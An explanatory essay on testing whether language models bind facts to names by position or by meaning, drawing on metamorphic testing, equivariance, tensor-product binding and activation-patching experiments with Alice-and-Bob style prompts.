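# Using Task Symmetries to Test Whether Neural Networks Bind Information by Position or by Meaning

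## What binding is, and what a model could bind to

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?", a competent model continues with "pear". To do so, it has to link Bob with the pear and Alice with the apple until it reaches the question. Researchers use the term binding for keeping together the pieces of information that belong to the same object or fact, so that a system can retrieve one from another.

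A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. The model might use the position of Bob's fact in the text, the word "Bob", the person it refers to, or an internal mark that depends on none of these. One way to find out is to use task symmetries, which are changes to the input that either preserve the correct answer or change it in a way the tester can predict. For example, if the two sentences trade places, Bob still eats the pear. A network that finds his fact by position must now look in a different place, but one that uses his name can find it as before.

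### The binding problem

The words "Alice", "apple", "Bob" and "pear" alone don't determine who eats what, because they also fit a text in which Alice eats the pear and Bob the apple. Neural networks represent words and concepts as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the easiest way to hold several concepts at once is to add their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then have the same vector, because addition ignores order.

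Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a measure of what such a code lacks. They separate a feature code F, which records the features present in a scene, from an object code O, which records the combinations of features present. The binding information in a network's internal representation Z is I(O; Z | F), the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about the objects for an observer who already has the feature list. In the Alice and Bob example, an observer who has all four words and considers the two pairings equally likely lacks exactly one bit. With twenty people and twenty foods, there are 20 factorial pairings, and the observer lacks about 61 bits. Binding is still a problem in computer vision. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, Huang and colleagues found that the single vector summarising the image contained less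 than half of the binding information, although the vectors for the separate patches contained nearly all of it.

Psychologists met the problem first, also in vision. Different cells in the visual system respond to colour, shape and motion, so something has to match each colour with the right shape. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register single features early and in parallel across the visual field, and that attention then acts as the "glue" that joins features into objects, one location at a time. In one experiment, people searched cards of up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so that neither colour nor shape alone identified it, search time rose steadily with the number of letters, at an estimated 60 milliseconds or so per item scanned. When the target was any blue letter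 or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. The theory also predicts that features can recombine wrongly without attention. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, describe the typical case, in which people who briefly see a red B and a green C while their attention is divided often perceive a green B and a red C. Treisman and Gelade's theory binds features by position, because it joins those that come from the same place.

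Labelling each item with its role does not solve the binding problem, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. With role labels, the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes a set of six features: loving, hating, John and Bill as agents, and Mary and Sally as patients (the people loved or hated). The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same six. Similarly, marking Alice and Bob as eaters and both fruits as eaten does not show who eats which fruit. A separate feature for each complete combination, such as "Bob-who-eats-the-pear", would record the pairing, but the network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought requires symbols that contain other symbols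 as parts, and that a network could supply these only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine.

Paul Smolensky offered a way to keep the vectors in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The tensor product of two vectors multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which produces a table. Suppose Alice is (1, 0), Bob is (0, 1), the apple is (2, 1) and the pear is (1, 3). Adding all four gives (4, 5), whoever eats what. Now take the tensor product of each food with its eater and add the two tables:

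apple ⊗ Alice + pear ⊗ Bob = a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3)

pear ⊗ Alice + apple ⊗ Bob = a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1)

The two situations now have different codes. Multiplying the first table by Bob's vector returns (1, 3), the vector for the pear. In Smolensky's scheme, the foods are "fillers" and the eaters are "roles". McCoy and colleagues note that this way of recovering a filler is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

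The arithmetic works just as well with a vector for "second fact" in place of Bob's. Tensor products therefore show how a network could bind two items together, but not what a trained network binds the pear to.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a starting vector, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. Every layer reads from and adds to the vector at each token, which is called the residual stream at that token. Position encodings provide information about the tokens' relative positions.

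Information moves between tokens through attention, which Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) describe in terms of keys and values in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. A layer computes both from each token's vector. The keys determine whether a later token draws on that vector, and the values are the information that token then receives. "Bob eats the pear" can affect the answer only through these key-value pairs, so what a model binds by depends largely on what its keys contain.

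In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The vector at "Bob" in the second sentence therefore cannot contain information about the pear, which comes later, but the vector at "pear" can contain information about Bob. To answer "What does Bob eat?", the model can look for a food whose vector also contains information about Bob. "Who eats the pear?" is harder because the answer is at a token whose vector has no information about the pear. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) reason in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in such cases the model must first obtain a pointer to "Bob" and then follow it.

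The pairing of Bob with the pear holds only in this text, so the model cannot have learned it in training. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) observe in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the pairing must be in the vectors, not in the network's permanent weights. Researchers can therefore study it by activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, in which they replace part of the network's internal state with the state from another input and observe the output.

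Suppose the original input is the text about Alice and Bob, and the counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement, is "Carol eats the fig. Dan eats the plum. What does Carol eat?" We first run the model on the counterfactual input and record its query state, which is the residual stream at the last token of the question, at some middle layer. We then run the model on the original input, overwrite the query state at the same layer with the recorded one, and run the remaining layers.

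If the model still answers "pear", the overwritten state played no part in the choice at that layer. If it answers "fig", the recorded state already contained the other text's answer. If the state had contained only the name "Carol", the later layers would have nothing to match it with, and the model should give no clear answer. The informative outcome is "apple", because the counterfactual text never mentions that food, so the recorded state must have contained something like "the first one", which the later layers applied to Alice and Bob.

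Even then, the position could be that of the fact, the name or the token. Alice's fact and her name both come first, and if every word is one token, "apple" and "fig" are both the fourth token of their texts.

### The candidate keys

A key here is whatever the model uses to look up Bob's fact. There are at least seven possible keys. In the table's token numbers, each word and each full stop counts as one token.

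| Candidate key | What it is in the example |
|---|---|
| Token position | tokens 6 to 9 |
| Order of mention of the fact | the second fact |
| Order of mention of the name | the second name |
| Word identity | the word "Bob" |
| Referent | the person Bob, however the text names him |
| Arbitrary tag | a mark shared by "Bob" and "pear" and independent of both words |
| Pointer to the answer | a reference to the word "pear" itself |

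"Position" can mean at least two things. Token position is the place of a word or word piece in the input. Order of mention is whether a fact or entity comes first, second or third, however many words lie between. Adding "at noon" to the end of "Alice eats the apple" moves "Bob", the first word of the next sentence, from token 6 to token 8, but his fact is still the second.

A person's position among the names can also differ from the position of their fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates the two by using sentences with two subjects. In "Alice and Carol eat the apple. Bob eats the pear", Bob is the third person named but the subject of the second fact.

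Much confusion in this literature comes from treating these as the same thing. Feng and Steinhardt report that binding is independent of position, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a "positional mechanism". Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encodings of individual tokens, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "position" to mean a clause's index in the list. The two findings are compatible, because a model could ignore token position encodings and still depend on the clause index.

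"Meaning" can also refer to either word identity, which is the word that appears, or the referent, which is the person it stands for. In "Bob is Alice's brother. Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Alice's brother eat?", the question refers to Bob without using his name, so a model that could only match the question's words against the facts would fail, and might even pick Alice. Conversely, a text about two people called Bob uses the same word for two referents.

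The tag and the pointer fit under neither heading. The model gives "Bob" and "pear" the same tag, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID, and later looks for the item with the matching tag. A pointer leads directly to "pear", so it is useless in any text where that word does not occur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lookup by pointer reflexive retrieval. In lexical retrieval, the model finds the answer through the word named in the question, and in positional retrieval, through where the fact comes in the order of mention. The nine models they examined used a mixture of all three, so looking for a single key may be a mistake for some models and some texts.

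### Invariance and equivariance

Invariance and equivariance describe how a quantity responds when the input changes. Let f(x) be the quantity for input x, and let T be a transformation of the input. The quantity is invariant under T if it stays the same, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). It is equivariant if it changes by a rule S that is the same for every input, so that f(T(x)) = S(f(x)). Invariance is the special case in which S changes nothing.

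Renaming Bob as Dan in both the facts and the question leaves the correct answer, "pear", invariant. Swapping the two foods changes the correct answer to "apple", so here S applies the same swap to the answer. Both changes are task symmetries, and software testers would call the required link between the outputs before and after each change a metamorphic relation.

The same definitions apply to internal states, but the result can differ. If the two sentences swap places, the answer should remain "pear", but a query state that encodes the order of mention must change from "second" to "first". A state that encodes only the name stays the same. Renaming Bob changes the state that encodes the name but not the one that encodes order. The correct answer is the same throughout, so the outputs of a model that makes no mistakes cannot show which of these two keys it uses. Telling them apart requires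 examining the model's internal states or finding texts on which it makes mistakes.

### Why the key matters

A model with the wrong key can still answer many questions correctly. If every question in a test is about the last fact, a model that always returns the last food in the text scores perfectly. It fails when a question is about Bob and his sentence comes first.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, produced a failure of this sort in transformers trained from scratch on a related task. Each problem began with three arbitrary tokens, the third repeating either the first or the second, and the model had to complete another sequence by the same rule. In one training condition, every token only ever played one of the two roles, so a model could learn each token's role and ignore the pattern. When Li and Webb reversed the roles,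 models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules could no longer do the task, while models trained with a larger vocabulary still could. Accuracy on new problems with the original roles was near its ceiling and did not reveal this difference.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) illustrate the general point with a case from animal research in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Psychologists took success on a matching task as a sign that an animal grasps the relations "same" and "different", until further experiments found that some animals solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained. A wrong answer on a reordered text does not by itself prove that binding failed, either, because a network may bind Bob to the pear correctly and still answer "apple" if a later stage of processing introduces an error.

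## Testing a program when the right answer is unknown

Someone who writes a text about Alice and Bob knows that Bob eats the pear, so they can easily check a model's answer. The model's internal states are harder to check, because a query state is a long list of numbers and nobody knows what they should be. But a hypothesis about the model's key predicts how swapping the two sentences will affect those numbers. Software engineers developed the logic of such tests for ordinary programs whose correct output nobody knows.

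### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any way to decide whether an output is correct, such as a list of expected results or a person who checks each one. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) describes the oracle problem as a situation where no oracle exists or using one would take too many resources. For example, when a program finds the shortest route between two places in a large road network, anyone can confirm that the route connects them, but confirming that no other route is shorter may take as much work as finding the route.

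Elaine Weyuker examined software whose right answer is unknown in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). One remedy is to write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. Liu and colleagues point out that the two programs may share a fault and can then agree on a wrong answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr and colleagues, sorts oracles into four kinds. Specified oracles come from a formal description of what the program should do. Derived oracles come from other information about the program, such as the behaviour of an earlier version. Implicit oracles catch failures that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Human oracles are people who judge the output.

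### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using each test that a program had apparently passed to build a new test, aimed at errors the first might have missed. The method did not require an oracle, which is a way to check whether an output is correct, and this became its main appeal. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this technique for generating tests became a standard way of testing systems that lack an oracle.

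Its central concept is the metamorphic relation, a property that a correct program's outputs must satisfy across two or more related inputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

Here P is the program, R_i is a relation between inputs and R_o is a relation between outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy R_i, the outputs must satisfy R_o. For the route finder, let x₁ be a request for a route from A to B and x₂ a request for a route from B to A. If every road runs both ways, the two routes must have the same length, whatever that length is.

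To use a relation, the tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies R_i, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy R_o. The task symmetries described earlier have this form. The follow-up input is x₂ = T(x₁), and the outputs must satisfy P(x₂) = S(P(x₁)).

R_o can be an inequality. For example, adding an alternative to a web search with OR should never reduce the number of results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recall in *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* that Microsoft's Live Search once returned 11,783 results for "GLIF" and none for "GLIF OR 5Y4W". The follow-up input can also depend on the first output. In another of their examples, Bing translated the Chinese for "I love to eat apples" as "I love to eat". A user who knows no English could find the error by translating the result back into Chinese and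 seeing that the word for "apples" was missing.

### The sine example

In their 2016 survey, Segura, Sánchez and colleagues introduce the method using the identity sin(π − x) = sin(x), with x in radians. A tester can check that a program returns the same value for 12 and π − 12 without knowing the sine of either number. In the notation above, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is P(x₂) = P(x₁).

Three faulty programs are meant to compute sin(x). The first returns x − x³/6, which is only the first two terms of an infinite series for the sine. The second uses the identity sin²(x) = 1 − cos²(x) but omits the square root. The third returns twice the correct value.

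| Program | Output at 1 | Output at π − 1 | Output at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sine | 0.8415 | 0.8415 | −0.8415 |
| x − x³/6 | 0.8333 | 0.5046 | −0.8333 |
| 1 − cos²(x) | 0.7081 | 0.7081 | 0.7081 |
| 2 sin(x) | 1.6829 | 1.6829 | −1.6829 |

Checking the relation reveals the error in the first program, because 0.8333 and 0.5046 should be equal. It misses the error in the second, which returns the same wrong value twice. Testing more inputs would not help, because sin²(x) is also unchanged when π − x replaces x.

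Under a different relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), the first program now passes because changing the sign of x also changes the sign of x³, and the second now fails because a square is never negative. The third program passes both relations, so detecting its error requires a property that fails when the output is doubled, such as sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. For this program, the left side equals 4.

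### Violations and passes

If a relation holds for every correct program, a violation proves that the program is faulty. The violation doesn't show which output is wrong. For example, the user of the translation service could not tell which direction of translation had lost the apples.

A violation proves that a program is faulty only if every correct program must satisfy the relation. Computers store π approximately, so even a correct sine program can return two values that differ in the last decimal places, and the tester must allow a small tolerance. Relations about language are less reliable, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that in large-scale tests of language models, more than a third of the violations his group checked by hand were false alarms. Some relations express only what a user expects. Zhou and colleagues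 found that Google listed different "American inventors" for the same query in English and in Chinese, which may surprise the user without being a programming error.

A pass proves much less, because the program may violate the relation on inputs that nobody tried, or satisfy it on every input and still be wrong, like the program that doubles the sine. Testing more inputs helps only with the first problem.

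The same logic can test a hypothesis about a network's internal states, for instance that its query state encodes Bob's name and nothing about order. The relation then follows from the hypothesis, so a violation counts against the hypothesis even if the network answers every question correctly. A pass does not distinguish the hypothesis from others that predict the same result.

### Self-testing and the linearity test

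Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993) that, for some functions, random tests can nearly eliminate doubt about untried inputs. One example is a program f that is meant to multiply by 3 modulo N, where numbers wrap around to 0 after N − 1. Multiplication by a constant is linear, so f(x) + f(y) should equal f(x + y) for all x and y. The tester draws x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation.

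Let δ be the fraction of all pairs (x, y) on which the equation fails. The theorem is:

If δ < 2/9, some exactly linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of all inputs.

Suppose 500 random pairs all pass. If δ were 1% or more, this would happen with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The tester can therefore be confident that δ is below 1%, and so that f agrees with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs, even though the tester may have tried almost none of them.

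The proof constructs the linear function from f itself. For each x, let g(x) be the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), the equation fails for at least half of all y, so the two functions differ on at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. The proof then shows that g is exactly linear when δ is below 2/9.

That limit cannot be raised for linear functions in general. Consider a program that rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3 in arithmetic modulo 27. The equation fails on exactly 2/9 of pairs, yet no linear function matches the program on more than a third of inputs. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* (1996) for the case where the inputs are strings of bits and the output is a single bit. They showed that f differs from some linear function on at most a fraction δ of inputs,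 whatever the value of δ.

The test does not identify which linear function f is close to. A program that multiplies by 5 instead of 3, or one that always returns 0, passes every time. Checking that f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3 at random x would catch both errors, because it adds the requirement that f(1) = 3.

The theorem also requires that the tester can draw inputs uniformly from the whole domain and that the sum of any two inputs is also an input. Ordinary texts do not meet these conditions, so a network's success on 10,000 reordered texts provides no comparable guarantee about untested texts.

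### How many faults relations catch

Researchers measure the strength of a set of tests by planting faults in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test "kills" the mutant if it exposes the change.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test how closely relations can match an oracle at catching faults. They recruited computing students with no commercial experience, trained them briefly and asked them to find relations for five Java programs. For comparison, the researchers ran random tests and checked the outputs against the original program, which served as the oracle. A small number of varied relations caught about as many faults as the oracle, even though the students had found the relations without any systematic method.

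Variety among relations matters because two relations can test almost the same thing. If a program satisfies one relation under T and another under U for every input, it must also satisfy the combined relation for T followed by U, so testing the combination adds nothing. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the relations that were best at catching faults made the program behave very differently on the source and follow-up inputs. If both runs follow the same path through the code, a fault can distort both outputs in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal it.

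Metamorphic relations did much worse in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019). Saha and Kanewala tested a k-nearest-neighbours classifier from Weka, a collection of machine-learning software. This kind of classifier gives a new item the most common label among the k training examples most similar to it. They applied eleven relations, mainly from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. One requires predictions to stay the same when the columns of the data are reordered. Another requires that when the class labels are swapped, the predictions are swapped in the same way.

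The eleven relations killed 105 of 709 mutants, or 14.8%. The same relations killed 19 of 24, or 79%, in Xie and colleagues' earlier study. Saha and Kanewala think the results differ because the earlier study chose mutants that did not represent the faults a real program might contain.

The 14.8% needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison in the same study. Saha and Kanewala took 100 random mutants from each of their two mutation tools, and the relations killed 43.6% of the first tool's mutants and 35.1% of the second's. If the relations killed about 35 of the 100 mutants from the second tool, a total of 14.8% means they killed only about 70 of the 609 from the first, or 11%, far below 43.6%. The study also has no oracle benchmark like Liu and colleagues', so it is unclear how many of the mutants could have been caught on the same inputs. It does show that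 plausible relations can miss most of a large set of planted faults.

The relation that permutes class labels was among the most effective, possibly because it requires the output to change. A classifier that always returns the same label passes every test that requires an unchanged prediction, but fails when the labels are swapped. Similarly, a model that answers "pear" to every question about Alice and Bob passes a test that swaps the sentences but fails one that swaps the foods.

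### Where relations come from

Testers have to know something about a task before they can write a relation for it, and for a long time they started from scratch with each program. Catalogues reduced this work. Murphy and colleagues made an early list for machine learning with six types of change, including adding a constant to the data, permuting it and leaving part of it out. Segura and colleagues listed six relations between the outputs of web services, such as one set of results containing another. A YouTube search, for example, should return the same set of videos whether the user sorts by date or by rating.

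Zhou and colleagues proposed a much broader pattern called symmetry, which they define, following the physicist Philip Anderson, as "the existence of different viewpoints from which the system appears the same". Two studies from 2017 had suggested the idea to them. In one, researchers rotated the whole simulated world around a drone. The drone should have avoided obstacles just as before, but in some cases it flew straight into one. In the other, engineers at Adobe treated a series of measurements as a shape on a graph. Transforming the shape and then fitting a statistical model should give the same result as fitting the model first and then transforming the fitted model. Testing this requirement, which is an equivariance, exposed three previously unknown bugs.

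Zhou and colleagues then looked for symmetries that reverse a direction. Sorting products from cheapest to most expensive should give the reverse of sorting them from most expensive to cheapest. A face-recognition program should find the same faces in a mirror image, and a video-analysis service should identify the same static objects when the video runs backwards. They tested 65 commercial websites, along with mapping, face-recognition and video services, and report that none of the systems satisfied the symmetries.

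A pattern helps a tester think of relations, but it doesn't show which ones the tester has overlooked. Li and colleagues try to derive relations systematically with their framework NOETHER, named after Emmy Noether, the mathematician who connected symmetries in physics with conservation laws. The starting point is a family of programs with a common mathematical structure, such as simulators of nuclear reactors or systems that plan database queries. An expert describes the operations that matter in that family and sorts them into eight kinds of structure, including symmetry, order and reversal in time. A fixed procedure then turns each structure into relations. For a symmetry, the relation is

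P(g·x) = ρ(g)·P(x)

where g transforms the input and ρ(g) is the matching transformation of the output. This is the definition of equivariance, with g in place of T and ρ(g) in place of S. In the database family, one such relation requires the result to stay the same when the query combines two tables in the opposite order.

Li and colleagues state several limits. The expert must still supply the description, and the list of eight structures is a hypothesis based on the families they studied. They prove that their procedure finds every relation of the kind it can derive, but acknowledge that this is true by construction. It does not find every relation expressible in the family's operations. For example, engineers routinely check that a reactor simulator does not treat the effect of two groups of control rods as the sum of their separate effects, and NOETHER cannot derive this check. The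 framework also excludes software that has no algebraic description. Li and colleagues include language-model agents here because the properties that matter for these agents are statistical.

### Faults that respect the symmetry

Some faults preserve the relation being tested, so no number of test inputs will reveal them. Suppose the relation is P(T(x)) = S(P(x)) and a fault turns P into P′. If P′(T(x)) = S(P′(x)) also holds for every x, P′ passes every test of that relation.

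For example, a function might return the midpoint of two numbers, (a + b)/2. Tripling both inputs should triple the output. If a fault changes the plus to a minus, the function returns −2 for 2 and 6 instead of 4. It returns −6 for 6 and 18, which is three times −2, so it passes this test. Adding 10 to both 2 and 6 exposes the fault, because the output should rise by 10 but stays at −2.

Li and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that scaling relations would kill almost none of the mutants made by a common Java tool, because most of the tool's changes preserve scaling. They tested six small functions, and the scaling relation killed two of 40 mutants (the paper gives a total of 44, but its rows add up to 40). Both were among the four mutants of a function that computes the length of a hypotenuse. The scaling relation killed none of the midpoint function's three mutants, while a relation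 that shifts both inputs killed all three.

Li and colleagues say the relation caught the two exceptions because both mutants break scaling, but this explains only one of them. That mutant replaces a square root with the constant 1, so its output no longer grows with the inputs. The other always returns 0, and three times 0 is still 0, so the relation as they state it could not have caught this mutant. Algebra alone shows that the relation cannot detect errors that preserve scaling. The experiment measures how often ordinary coding errors do so, and six small functions are weak evidence on that.

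In the same study, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify three-dimensional shapes, such as spheres and cones, from sets of points, and planted 20 faults in it. Five of these gave the wrong sign to a term of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and none of the three sets of relations they compared detected any of the five. They explain that a classifier with a reversed sign in its output layer still gives the same label, right or wrong, however the tester rotates the shape. Detecting the errors in the loss requires comparing predictions with true labels. NOETHER's relations caught all five faults of another kind, which reversed the sign of the gradient during training, but Li and colleagues had chosen that kind of fault to suit one of those relations.

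On eight Java functions, the relations NOETHER derived from algebra caught 26 of 57 deliberately introduced faults (mutants), while relations found by an automated evolutionary search caught 40. But the algebraic approach can identify some undetectable faults before anyone runs a test.

Binding tests have the same limitation. A model that always gives the other person's food would answer "apple" when asked what Bob eats. Swapping the two sentences, or renaming Bob to Dan throughout the text, would not change that answer. Swapping the foods would change it to "pear", as the relation requires. The model would pass all three tests while getting every question wrong, though a single question with a known answer would reveal the error.

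## Which transformations can tell position from meaning

Testing which key a model uses requires a hypothesis that predicts how a change to the text affects both the model's internal state and its answer.

### Conditions on the answer and on the internal state

The condition on the answer is the equation for equivariance:

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

Here g changes x, a text with its question, and ρ(g) makes the matching change to the model's answer, f(x). *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to prompts with labelled examples. Reordering the examples should not affect the predicted label, while renaming the labels should rename the predicted label to match.

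The condition on the internal state has the same form:

h(gx) ≈ σ(g) h(x)

Now h(x) is an internal state, such as the query state at some layer, and σ(g) is the change that g should make to it. The sign ≈ allows for noise and for other information in the state.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which the transformations form a group. This means every transformation can be undone, any two can be combined, and σ must preserve the combinations. For example, swapping two sentences twice restores the text, so applying σ(g) twice must restore the state. Adding words does not fit this definition, because repeating the change adds more words, but a tester can still compare the states before and after.

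The condition is a weak test unless the hypothesis limits what σ(g) can be. If a network gives every text a different state, we can define σ(g) as "find the text that produced this state, apply g to it, and look up the new state", and the equation will always hold. *Towards glass-box CNNs* (2021) makes the same point about image networks, showing that a suitable map always exists if the representation has an inverse and the transformations form a closed set. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) therefore requires a simple map, such as a linear one, that is the same for every input.

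Even that is too loose for testing binding, because the tester needs to know which map takes the original state to the transformed one. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) derives a necessary condition for discrete states: the original and transformed states must determine each other exactly. If the tester swaps the sentences, a state that encodes Bob's name and a state that encodes where his fact comes in the order both meet this condition, so meeting it doesn't show which of the two a state encodes.

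A specific prediction can tell position from meaning. Subtracting the query state for "What does Alice eat?" from the query state for "What does Bob eat?" in the same text removes whatever the text contributes equally to both. If the state encodes names, the difference is "Bob minus Alice", and swapping the sentences leaves it unchanged, so σ(g) multiplies it by 1. If the state encodes order, the difference is "second minus first", and the swap reverses its sign, so σ(g) multiplies it by −1, although the answer is still "pear". Zhou derives this reversal from the hypothesis that models find facts by order of mention, and measures it in real models.

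### What each key predicts

The table lists seven changes to "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?" Each cell gives the predicted change in the key for the question about Bob.

- **Renaming:** Dan replaces Bob in the fact and the question.
- **Reordering:** The two facts trade places.
- **Passive:** The facts become "The apple is eaten by Alice. The pear is eaten by Bob."
- **Filler:** Alice eats the apple "at noon".
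- **Two subjects:** Alice and Carol eat the apple.
- **Foods exchanged:** Alice eats the pear and Bob the apple.
- **Description:** Both versions begin with "Bob is Alice's brother", and the question changes to "What does Alice's brother eat?"

| Candidate key | Renaming | Reordering | Passive | Filler | Two subjects | Foods exchanged | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | same | 6–9 → 1–4 | 6–9 → 8–13 | 6–9 → 8–11 | 6–9 → 8–11 | same | same |
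| Order of the fact | same | second → first | same | same | same | same | same |
| Order of the name | same | second → first | same | same | second → third | same | same |
| Word identity | "Bob" → "Dan" | same | same | same | same | same | "Bob" → "Alice's brother" |
| Referent | Bob → Dan | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Arbitrary tag | same | depends on the tagging rule | same | same | depends on the tagging rule | same | same |
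| Pointer to the answer | same | same | same | same | same | "pear" → "apple" | same |

Reordering the facts separates the three positional keys (token position, the order of facts and the order of names) from the word, the referent and the pointer. Adding filler separates token position from the other two positional keys, and giving one fact two subjects separates the order of facts from the order of names. Only replacing a name with a description separates the word from the referent, because switching to a text about Dan changes both.

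The passive column matches the filler column except in the token numbers, but the passive also puts the food before the name. In a transformer, the vector at "Bob" can then contain information about the pear, which was impossible in the active sentence. A network might compute the answer differently even if its key stays the same.

The tag hypothesis gives no firm prediction unless it specifies how the network assigns tags. If the first fact always gets tag 1 and the second tag 2, reordering the facts changes Bob's tag exactly as it changes his fact's order of mention. No column can then separate the tag from order of mention, so separating them requires altering the stored tags directly.

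A state that didn't depend on the question would also show "same" in every column, so evidence for a key has to include at least one predicted change. For the referent, the only predicted change is under renaming.

### Why correct answers cannot reveal the key

Suppose a model works out a key k(x) from the question and the text, finds the fact with that key, and returns its food. Suppose also that the key picks out the right fact in every text we try. Then f(x) equals the correct answer c(x) for all of these texts. A task symmetry is by definition a change for which c(gx) = ρ(g) c(x). It follows that

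f(gx) = c(gx) = ρ(g) c(x) = ρ(g) f(x)

The key k has dropped out. The model passes the test whether k is a name, a place in the list or a tag.

This happens because the model computes a new key for each text. When Bob's sentence moves to the front, a model that uses order of mention computes "first" instead of "second" and still finds the pear, while a model that uses the name computes "Bob" both times. Testing more texts or more elaborate symmetries won't distinguish the two models as long as both keep answering correctly.

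Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. If we can only ask the model questions and check its answers, all the keys that produce correct answers belong to one equivalence class.

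Errors can help show whether a model binds by position or by meaning. A model that miscounts the facts would tend to give the food from a neighbouring fact, while one that confuses names might give Rob's food for Bob's. The probabilities a model assigns to each food can provide similar evidence before its answer changes, for instance if "pear" becomes less likely whenever Bob's fact is in the middle of a list.

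When there are no errors or shifts in probability to observe, the tester must measure the internal state or alter it, and the two methods support different conclusions. If the query state changes from "second" to "first", it contains the order of mention, but later layers might ignore that information. If replacing the state changes the answer, the state affects the answer, though the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

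A failed internal test is not conclusive either. Lutz and colleagues point out that a network could run an algorithm that respects a symmetry but store its intermediate results in a coordinate system that rotates from layer to layer. Its answers would be correct and equivariant, but its internal states would look disordered. To avoid this problem, they train networks in which every layer has to respect the symmetry.

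### Why two facts are too few

Suppose an experimenter alters the query state for a question about Alice and the answer changes from "apple" to "pear". The new state might mean "second fact", "last fact" or "Bob". It might also mean only "not the apple" because, as Zhou notes, any change of answer leads to the other food when there are only two facts. Damage that made the model choose between the foods at random would produce "pear" half the time.

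With only two facts, reversing them, rotating them by one place and swapping the first with the last also all give the same text. In longer lists, these changes can give different texts.

A test needs at least four facts, because positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval should each lead to a different food, and a replacement that has no effect should lead to a fourth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that some earlier work on binding used lists of only two or three.

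### A four-fact test

The original input is "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. Carol eats the plum. Dave eats the fig. What does Dave eat?" The counterfactual input is "Bob eats the plum. Dave eats the apple. Alice eats the pear. Carol eats the fig. What does Alice eat?" Following Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the experimenter copies the query state from the counterfactual run into the original run and reads the answer.

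If the model answers "plum", the copied state contained "third", because Carol's fact is third in the original. "Apple" means the state contained the name "Alice", and "fig" means the replacement had no effect. "Pear" is ambiguous, since the state might contain either a pointer to the pear or the already retrieved answer. Changing Alice's food in the counterfactual to a quince distinguishes the two possibilities, because the original text contains no quince to point to. If the model now answers "quince", the state contained the answer.

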